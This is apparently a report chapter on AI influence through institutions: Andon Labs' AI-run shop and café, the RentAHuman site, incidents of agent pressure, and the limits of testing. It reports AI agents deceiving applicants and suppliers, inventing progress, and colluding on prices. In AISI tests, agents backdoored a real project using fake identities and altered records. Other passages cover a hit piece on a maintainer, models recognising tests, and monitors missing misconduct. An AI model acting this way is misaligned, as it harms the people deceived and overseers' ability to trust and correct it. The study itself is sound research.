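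We also learn little from these experiments about trust that develops over months, because each conversation was between strangers and lasted at most ten rounds. A lobbyist may spend a year being useful to an official before asking for anything, and an AI assistant could do the same. A long relationship might make the assistant's advice more persuasive, but it would also give the official more chances to catch its mistakes.

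In all of these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade people and chose what it should argue for. The results are therefore evidence of how well an AI can persuade, not of whether it would start doing so on its own initiative. Evidence on that question comes from laboratories' tests before release and from incidents in which agents put unprompted pressure on people.

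## Field trials of AI managers and a measured market for hired people

Running a business takes hundreds of ordinary decisions over many months. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, gives AI agents real money to test whether they can make those decisions, and in 2026 it began giving them staff as well.

Andon Labs held its first trials with vending machines and small office shops. In 2025 it ran Project Vend with the AI company Anthropic, in which an agent called Claudius managed a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* recounts that Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In a second phase, with a newer model and better tools, most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts and impostors. People did the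 physical work. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company would help its vending agents with ordering and restocking for a fee.

Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the AI agent running another vending machine to give away all its inventory, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the gifts included a PlayStation 5. So an AI with money can use persuasion but is also vulnerable to it, because people will try to talk it into giving the money away.

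### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market, which opened in April 2026, was a much larger trial. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the stock, which includes books, candles and games, and set the prices and opening hours. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian news item, Luna also applied for a loan, and it found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review.

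Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna didn't always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. When one remarked that its camera was off, it answered that it was an AI and had no face. It explained that the shop being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but if this one is right, Luna withheld a fact to help it recruit. That is a mild deception, and Luna gave it up as soon as somebody asked, but few applicants for a gift shop job would think to ask whether the manager is human.

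Luna made many mistakes that a human manager would be unlikely to make. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront, and it couldn't draw its own logo consistently. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. etailment, a German trade site, reports that Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

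Two doctors who visited in June spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs, The Next Web reports. Luna was offline when they came, and nobody had authorised the employee to take payment. They then received contradictory instructions and payment links that didn't work, and sometimes got no reply. The mugs arrived broken. Many of these failures involved memory and follow-through rather than difficult reasoning. An AI seeking influence through institutions would need both, since it would have to keep track of its promises and cover stories for years.

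### A lenient manager

Luna was a very forgiving boss. etailment reports that it gave no warning for 27 late arrivals. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a second-hand summary of Andon Labs' findings from its first four months with AI managers, says that Luna and a similar agent in Stockholm approved every request for time off. Seven of those requests came with less than 48 hours' notice, and approving them left the store closed.

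Luna sometimes broke rules that protect workers because it was trying to be kind. When an employee who was saving for a car asked to work every day in May, Luna agreed, which violated California labour law. It later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one". Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna overlooked labour law unless the employees paid attention to it.

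According to Success, Luna revised the staff handbook after camera footage showed an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour, and it paid women $2 an hour less than a man it had hired. There were too few employees to tell whether sex was the reason. Luna raised its offers when people negotiated, which could also explain the gap.

A manager this lenient would struggle to direct staff towards a distant goal, but its staff would have little reason to leave or complain. This leniency may not last. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests, so businesses that choose a model for its profits may end up with a harsher manager.

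### The first dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believed this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person, but people led Luna to the decision. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. An Andon Labs staff member told it to look up its rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable.

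Even then, Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Published accounts differ about earlier warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna had given the employee warnings and extra training for months, which is hard to reconcile with etailment's report of 27 late arrivals without a warning. Scottish Legal News reports that the person prompting Luna told it about earlier warnings.

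The episode is weak evidence that an AI manager will use power over its staff on its own initiative. It is better evidence that people at a company can get an AI to recommend something they already want to do. The employee might reasonably feel that nobody in particular had decided to fire him.

### What the shop earned and lost

Published figures for the shop's losses vary widely, mostly because they come from different months.

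| Published | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | About $13,000 lost | bzh.life, relaying Bloomberg |
| Mid-August 2026 | $61,186 of the $100,000 left | LobsterBlog, in its summary of Andon Labs' findings |
| Mid-September 2026 | Just over $60,000 left, after takings of about $20,000 | etailment, relaying t3n and Der Spiegel |

The balance fell by about $39,000 in five months. If the takings went into the same account, Luna must have spent about $59,000. Luna spent some of that on fittings and stock that the shop still has, so the fall in cash overstates the loss. But Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for running the AI. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If Luna's budget covered the rent, the rent would explain nearly the whole fall. If Andon Labs paid it separately, the trial used up about $96,000 in cash, including the AI costs.

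Luna predicted in April that it would be profitable within three months, though its founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. Its sales of $20,000 over roughly 150 days averaged about $133 a day. Some of those sales probably came from people curious about the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report that found no customers there.

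The shop had been losing money since the spring, but the full headline of an automatically written entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), suggests that the dismissal led to the losses.

### What people did for Luna

In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's thirteenth day, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. It had ordered tinned seafood, arranged to sell local artists' work and changed the staff schedule without asking for approval. When a checkout tool broke, it asked "the Board", its name for the people at Andon Labs, to fix it.

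The Next Web, by contrast, says that every important decision followed a human prompt. Both descriptions could be fair, since ordering greeting cards is a minor decision. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases.

The company also supplied everything that required a legal person. It signed the lease, obtained the permits and formally employs the workers, whose pay it guarantees. If Luna cancels a shift, people sort out the wages. The landlord therefore has a tenant it can sue, and the employees have a contract with an ordinary company. Nobody in the trial, except perhaps the lender that received the loan application, had to decide whether to accept an AI with no company behind it as a tenant, employer or borrower.

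Andon Labs had good reasons to keep paying for the shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for it except to market the start-up. The company would presumably add that it learns how agents fail. An AI can keep a failing business open as long as its sponsor gets something else from it.

### A café in Stockholm and a company of agents

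Andon Labs repeated the experiment with a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. The café has passed a Swedish labour inspection.

Mona was worse at ordering food. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". The café's problems resemble the shop's, but one company designed both trials, so they may share flaws that another developer would have fixed.

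In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which AI agents filled the other roles, including chief executive. In his account for Wired, the agents reported invented progress, such as user tests that had never taken place. They did little unless prompted, and then sometimes couldn't stop. After he joked about a company trip, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the credit he had bought for them. The company eventually produced a working prototype, after he limited how long the agents could talk in meetings.

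An AI that ran a secret organisation through other agents would need to know what they had really done, so it would be a serious problem if they invented progress. Human employees in the shop and the café could at least see that the eggs were useless.

### A website where software hires people

Luna recruited people one at a time by phone. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets software advertise jobs to many workers and pay them when they finish. Within two weeks, the site claimed 539,000 registered workers.

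For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 job postings that the site displayed publicly on 20 February. The postings had places for 12,049 workers, because a single posting can offer the same task to hundreds of people. The median price was $25 per worker.

Each posting has an identifier that shows how it reached the site. Of the 303 postings, 204 came through the ordinary web page and 99, about a third, came through channels designed for programs. Of these 99 postings, 52 came through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and 47 through MCP, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools.

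The two researchers separately read every posting and judged whether it was relevant to security. They measured their agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c).

Here p is the share of postings they agreed on, and c is the share they would have agreed on by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. They report a κ of 0.86, which would be strong agreement. But they also report 24 disagreements, which makes p about 0.92.

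These two figures are inconsistent. With 24 disagreements, c can't be much below 0.5, so κ can't exceed about 0.84. Since the coders judged most postings harmless, they would often have agreed by chance, and the true κ is probably between 0.6 and 0.75. That is still reasonable agreement, but the published number overstates how certain the labels are.

The researchers sorted the suspicious postings into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, information gathering, fake activity on social media, getting around login checks, and abuse of referral bonuses. Together the classes contain 35 postings, or 12 per cent of the total. Elsewhere the paper gives a count of 51 abusive postings, or 17 per cent, without explaining the difference.

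Some of the 35 postings are also less alarming than their labels suggest. Seven of the 12 information-gathering postings asked workers to phone a public library and check its opening hours. Another asked someone to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. The researchers include such tasks because the same method could collect information for an attack. That is a fair warning about what the site makes possible, but counting these tasks overstates how much abuse was happening.

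### What simple screening would catch

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules. One flagged postings that tried to move the conversation to another service, and another flagged those that offered many places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 postings, and the researchers considered only one of them harmless. The site had apparently used no such screening.

This result probably overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same 303 postings and could have fitted them to cases they had already seen. They would have to test the rules on new postings to find out. They also note that a careful poster could rephrase a request or split a large job into smaller ones.

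Screening also looks only for suspicious jobs, so it would miss an AI that posted an ordinary task, such as attending a meeting, at a normal price.

### Why a posting doesn't reveal who chose the task

A job posting that arrives through an API shows only that software submitted it. A person might have written a script that posts the same job a hundred times, with no AI involved, or told an AI assistant to hire somebody for a particular task. An AI might also have decided by itself to recruit someone.

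The researchers found several signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and other accounts reused nearly identical titles. Some postings asked workers to send results to an address that only works on the poster's own computer, which suggests that a program generated the text and nobody checked it. These signs make it likely that software was posting the jobs, but an ordinary script would produce most of them as well as an AI would. The account names are also weak evidence, since the account with 20 jobs used the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times.

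Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that people might have been directing the accounts that looked most like independent agents. They also note that an AI controlling a web browser would look like a human visitor. Nobody can tell from the postings alone which jobs an AI posted independently. An investigator would need the agent's instructions and a log of what it did before it posted the job.

Some of the postings may have been experiments or publicity, since more than half appeared in the site's first five days and the share from programmatic channels later fell to 24 per cent. Reece Rogers, who tried the site for Wired that month, earned nothing and found that its jobs were mostly publicity for AI start-ups.

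Mehta and Deshkumar had a similar experience when one of them followed an Instagram page, as a posting asked, and sent proof but never received a reply or any money. Workers had filled at most a few per cent of the 12,049 places. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 recorded no worker. The researchers suspect that some posters collect the work at the application stage and then disappear. A poster who does this saves money but can't build a reliable workforce.

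### Whether an AI could pay its own way

An AI with no sponsor would have to earn at least what it costs to run. Luna was far from supporting itself. Its revenue over five months was about the same as Andon Labs' bill for the AI, which would have left nothing for rent, wages or stock.

Retail is an unusually hard test, though, because an AI can't stack shelves or take cash, and shop rents in San Francisco are high. An AI that sold software would avoid most of these problems. Andon Labs also intends to switch to better models as they appear, and the improvement between the two phases of Project Vend suggests this could help a lot with routine trade. It may help less with fraud, which the later agent was still bad at resisting.

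### Who the workers thought they were working for

Finding people was the easiest part of these trials. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*, one employee at Andon Market called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his boss as almost a non-entity. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that others called the arrangement "nauseating and disgusting". On RentAHuman, the typical posting attracted 29 applications, and one that asked people to create accounts in bulk attracted 87.

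But these people hadn't necessarily agreed to work for an AI. RentAHuman labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 postings, including every posting from a programmatic channel, so applicants couldn't reliably tell whether an AI was hiring them. At Andon Market, the employees knew that a company would pay them regardless of what Luna did. They had accepted an AI supervisor, which is easier than relying on an AI for their wages.

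An AI could offer the same reassurance if a sponsor agreed to employ its staff. Liability for what the staff did would then depend largely on the sponsor's own involvement. The sponsor would also hold the lease, the permits and the bank account, so it could close the business quickly. Andon Labs expects to lose money and studies Luna's mistakes, so it is probably more willing to intervene than a sponsor making large profits would be.

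## Incidents in which AI agents put pressure on people

Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI, but it didn't press anyone who turned it down. In two cases from 2026, an AI agent did put pressure on a person who stood in its way, although nobody is known to have told it to. Both people maintained open-source software, which anyone can use and offer to improve. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide which changes to accept.

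### False identities in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of an exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most they could do.

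In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected customers, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. After the intended methods failed, it wrongly concluded that a public software project was connected to the simulated network and submitted a harmful change to it. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent spent 34 hours trying to get the change accepted. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and altered the record of its earlier work. It then used a second false identity to claim that someone else had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first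 to thank the second for its independent review.

The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. GitHub, the website that hosts the project, had blocked only some of the agent's attempts to register accounts, so stopping the change depended on human judgement. The people who objected could examine the code and see what it did, however many false identities the agent used. A bank clerk who opens an account for an AI's honest-looking company has nothing comparable to examine. Even in these incidents, UK AISI says that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance in several cases.

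An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and included instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. This is a small example of AIs cooperating without anyone arranging it, though they had all received the same task.

The evidence for this case is unusually good. AISI has records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules, and Anthropic published its own analysis. AISI is giving the records to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an independent review.

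The conduct began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not discover it until 28 July, through general monitoring of network traffic. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI paused its riskiest tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most evaluations about two months later, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

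### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered the project a minor speed improvement. PC Gamer reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined it because the project had reserved that task for human contributors.

The agent responded with a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". In the passage 404 Media quotes, it complained that he had turned down the code because an AI wrote it, not because anything was wrong with it. That was close to the real reason, but the post blamed Shambaugh personally for a project rule. Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog, and the agent later apologised, according to Matt's *Misaligned PRs*.

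The person who ran the agent eventually came forward anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. The operator gave the agent its own accounts and switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator did not explain why they kept it running for six days after it published the attack.

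The operator is therefore responsible for setting up the agent and letting it continue. It is less clear how much they shaped the post. Willison thought the code was clearly AI-generated and that the agent was autonomous enough to answer a rejection with a blog post. But a published post, like a job posting on RentAHuman, doesn't show whether a person or an agent decided on it, and 404 Media points out that a lot of the activity on a social network for AI agents had come from humans posing as AI.

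The operator's instructions and a complete log could settle the question, but each company that supplied a model would have only part of the log.

Ars Technica added to the confusion by attributing AI-invented quotations to Shambaugh, and later admitted doing so (Shambaugh, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Both agents failed to get what they asked for. Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o had more success, though only temporarily. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with the newer GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they were attached to GPT-4o and others because they relied on it for work. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

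Yudkowsky and Soares don't think GPT-4o was trying to cause the protests. A pattern of conversations in which the model urged users, unprompted, to demand its return might be evidence of a plan.

The protesters had an advantage over both agents because they were real customers, and OpenAI could please them by giving them what they wanted. The maintainer in the AISI case had nothing to gain from a harmful change. A misaligned AI that wanted to avoid replacement might therefore do better by making itself popular than by threatening or deceiving anyone, and its developer would find it hard to distinguish this from good service. But the protests delayed the withdrawal by only about six months, and OpenAI was able to remove the model throughout.

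### How often agents do this

One well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour occurs, but how common it is remains much less certain. AISI says it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or about 3 per cent. These rates may not apply to ordinary use, because customers don't normally get the models with these filters switched off. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the exercise within the rules. The runs were not fully independent either, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left.

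AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that each gave the model a hacking exercise and a chance to attack an outsider. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to the outsider in 60 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, and the other six in 8 per cent or fewer.

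Anthropic's newer models did so in at most 1 per cent of runs, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, which may partly explain their better results. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because it usually said that the results it saw were fabricated. The main measure was whether an agent attempted to deliver harmful code, which it can do without putting pressure on anyone.

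After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during other tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as severe. This suggests that severe cases are rare in that set, but an AI reviewer can miss misconduct if the agent's reasoning makes it look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues think Anthropic's usual monitor would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident for this reason.

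Public cases are also a skewed sample. Both maintainers worked on a website where anyone can read the discussion, and both refused. An office manager who gave in to a polite but misleading email from an agent might never realize there was anything to report.

### Task, imitation or power

AISI says the Mythos 5 agent was trying to complete the task it had been given. Anthropic agrees that the model was not pursuing goals of its own, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

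Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by simulating the incident from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful change. They edited the notes it was working from and let it continue. Even with 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, it continued the attack in every sample. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person.

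They then added a section to the notes telling the agent not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. So a clear prohibition usually stopped the agent, while information about harm did not. This fits an agent focused on its task, but it doesn't completely rule out a hidden aim, because an AI that expected someone to be watching might also obey.

Anthropic's replays also suggest that the model was easier to deter before the attack than to stop during it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Infobae reports that an explicit warning in the model's notes before the attack lowered its rate to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 per cent of replays,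 or 5 per cent when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum", because the agent's own progress notes made the plan look already approved.

The agent might have thought it was deceiving a character in the exercise. It often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, although a human who used such an assistant could have the same file. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue.

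Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the agent concluding during the attack that "the consequences are genuine", but the agent continued.

The agent that wrote the matplotlib post was more plausibly imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many complaints from people who felt unfairly rejected. After a rejection, a model could write a similar complaint without planning to gain anything from it. The apology is also consistent with imitation, since people sometimes apologise after arguing online.

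But shaming a maintainer can also be a way to get code accepted, so the agent may have been pursuing its task. An instruction to stand up for its opinions could also have led it to write the post. Researchers could test these explanations by giving many agents the same rejection and varying only the model and the instructions. If agents attacked the reviewer mostly when told to be assertive, the operator's instructions would explain more of the behavior than the model's own tendencies.

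The evidence for power-seeking is weaker. The Mythos 5 agent acquired accounts, and an agent tried to recruit others, but they used these resources for the exercise. None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's secure test environment. The evidence would be stronger if an agent kept its false identities after finishing its task, or kept building relationships with people it no longer needed. The agent that pressured the maintainer never succeeded, so nobody saw what it would have done after getting what it wanted.

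An agent whose only goal is to finish its task can still be dangerous if influence over institutions would help, as it would if the task were to increase a company's market share. If such an agent treated officials the way Mythos 5 treated the maintainer, it might deceive them whenever honest methods failed.

Clear limits would probably stop this kind of agent more often than one that wants power for itself. AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet. It had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

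## Why pre-deployment tests struggle to measure institutional influence

AISI was testing Mythos 5's ability to attack a network when it found that the model would deceive a maintainer. Developers and institutes also have tests of how well models persuade people, make money and acquire resources. Each test covers only part of the institutional route.

### What developers and institutes test

The simplest tests are scripted games between two AIs. In one game that OpenAI used, a model tries to get a donation from GPT-4o, which has an imaginary $100. OpenAI scored how often the model got a payment and how much it got. In another, the model tries to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word. In OpenAI's February 2025 tests, GPT-4.5 beat o3-mini by 10 percentage points at the word game. It also got donations more often than OpenAI's other models, but they were smaller because it asked for just two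 or three dollars. These games are easy to repeat, but GPT-4o isn't spending its own money and has no colleagues to ask for advice.

Manipulation studies test AI on human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design much like that of the UK institute's persuasion experiments, in which AI shifted policy opinions by about 13 points. In Google's design, one group has no AI, a second has an AI, and a third has an AI that is explicitly steered. The researchers also observe how participants act and debrief them afterwards. Google wants to measure how well manipulation works and how often a model tries it.

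Simulated businesses test whether an AI can make money. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) had agents run an imaginary vending machine. Each step was easy, but the agents often got worse over a long run. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat it, and customers may demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

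GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second, with $14,428. Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, which is about four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

The UK institute's RepliBench (2025) tests the component skills an AI would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there, including obtaining money and computing power. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to nine families. The models could rent servers but struggled to pass identity checks. These results are too old to show what current models can do.

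### How OpenAI and Google treat persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on which dangers to test for and guard against. The first version covered four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

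OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would track a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It did not say which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. It said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

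Influence over institutions is slow and hard to measure, so it fits OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger badly, but it could still be impossible to remedy. A developer that stops tracking a danger because it is hard to measure also has less reason to learn how to measure it. OpenAI keeps a separate list of research categories for dangers that don't yet meet its criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion wasn't even on that list. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

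Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps this category but calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough to cause severe harm. Google argues against very costly security for such a model because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. That is reasonable for a propaganda campaign that journalists can expose, but less reassuring if the AI also influences the newspapers and regulators that make up those defences.

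OpenAI has since partly reversed its decision. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The framework sets out three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). In October it made human agency one of five core values in the Model Spec, though it said current models don't yet fully reflect the new text (CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

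Google and OpenAI both treat manipulation mainly as something people do with a model. Google classes it as misuse, and OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference. An AI that won over officials for its own purposes would instead fall under loss of control or misalignment. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is close to gaining power through institutions, but an AI that runs a popular company may not face any countermeasures.

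### A year's influence in a short test

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. In May 2026, only 5 of its 228 tasks took 16 hours (two working days) or longer. Building a reputation or changing a law may take a year or more.

Developers also replace models too quickly for a year-long test. GPT-6 Astra was new to Andon Labs' leaderboard in September 2026, and by November the research institute Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. A year-long, real-time trial of GPT-6 Astra would probably end after most customers had moved to a later model.

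Vending-Bench 2 avoids this problem by fitting a year into 3,000 to 6,000 messages. But every run starts with the same $500 and no reputation. In the real economy, an AI with a year of good accounts could borrow money, and one that had served a city well could win a larger contract. Inc. Russia reports that in July 2026 runs, Claude Opus 5 planned to install a second vending machine, although the rules allowed only one. The limit keeps scores comparable, but it also stops the test from showing what an AI would do with its success.

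Real people also warn each other and change their behaviour. In another part of the July runs, three agents managed machines side by side. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, got the others to agree, and then cut its own price to $2.14. When Opus 5 matched that price, Sol complained to the simulated management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them, whereas a real landlord might have ended the leases.

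It is hard to predict which way this difference would change the results. A cheated supplier can warn others, which would make a dishonest AI less successful than in a simulation. But people also recommend businesses that treat them well, so a patient AI might do better.

### No agreed measure of success

Influence over a regulator has no obvious score, whereas a persuasion study can use a rating out of 100 and a simulated business can use a bank balance. Suppose an AI-run company lobbies to weaken a payment rule and the legislature weakens it. Testers would need to know whether the legislature would have done so anyway, but they can't observe the same legislature without the lobbying. Economists who have studied decades of recorded votes still disagree about whether donations change how legislators vote.

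*AutoVend* (2026) points out that even in a simulated business, the final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Its survey of business simulations also notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterward. A high balance in December might come from a good supplier the agent found in March or a lie it told in November.

Lies contribute to the scores. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September 2026 deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The score is based on the bank balance, which includes money gained through these tricks, so a developer that trained its model to be honest might see the score fall and think the model had become worse at business.

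Andon Labs could identify the lies because it could inspect the whole simulation. Outside a simulation, a buyer's email citing another wholesaler's lower price looks the same whether or not that wholesaler exists. An AI seeking power through institutions might make only true statements. Its company could hire a former official, fund a research institute and send a legislator an accurate briefing, all of which ordinary companies do. The harm would depend on the combined purpose of these steps and on whether people could still refuse the company later, and a test of one step can't measure either.

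### Testing people who haven't agreed

Testing an AI on real institutions would avoid the faults of a simulation, but the people in those institutions haven't agreed to take part. Findley and colleagues didn't tell the firms that sell companies about their experiment, but each firm spent only a few minutes answering an email. An AI that spent six months trying to win over the staff of a real agency could change decisions that affect thousands of people.

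Even milder experiments can cause outrage. In 2025, members of a Reddit debating forum learned that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly used AI accounts to argue with them. The members protested, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

An institution could agree to a test without telling its staff which approaches were part of it, as companies already do when they send employees fake phishing emails. A bank could use this method to test the staff who open accounts. Consent from a legislature's leaders would not be enough, because an experiment might change laws that bind everyone else.

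### Models that recognise a test

An AI may also behave differently if it realises it is being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from a paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, Claude suspected a set-up, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed small orders, bargained weakly and finished 12th. If its suspicions made it more cautious, its score understates how well it would run a real business.

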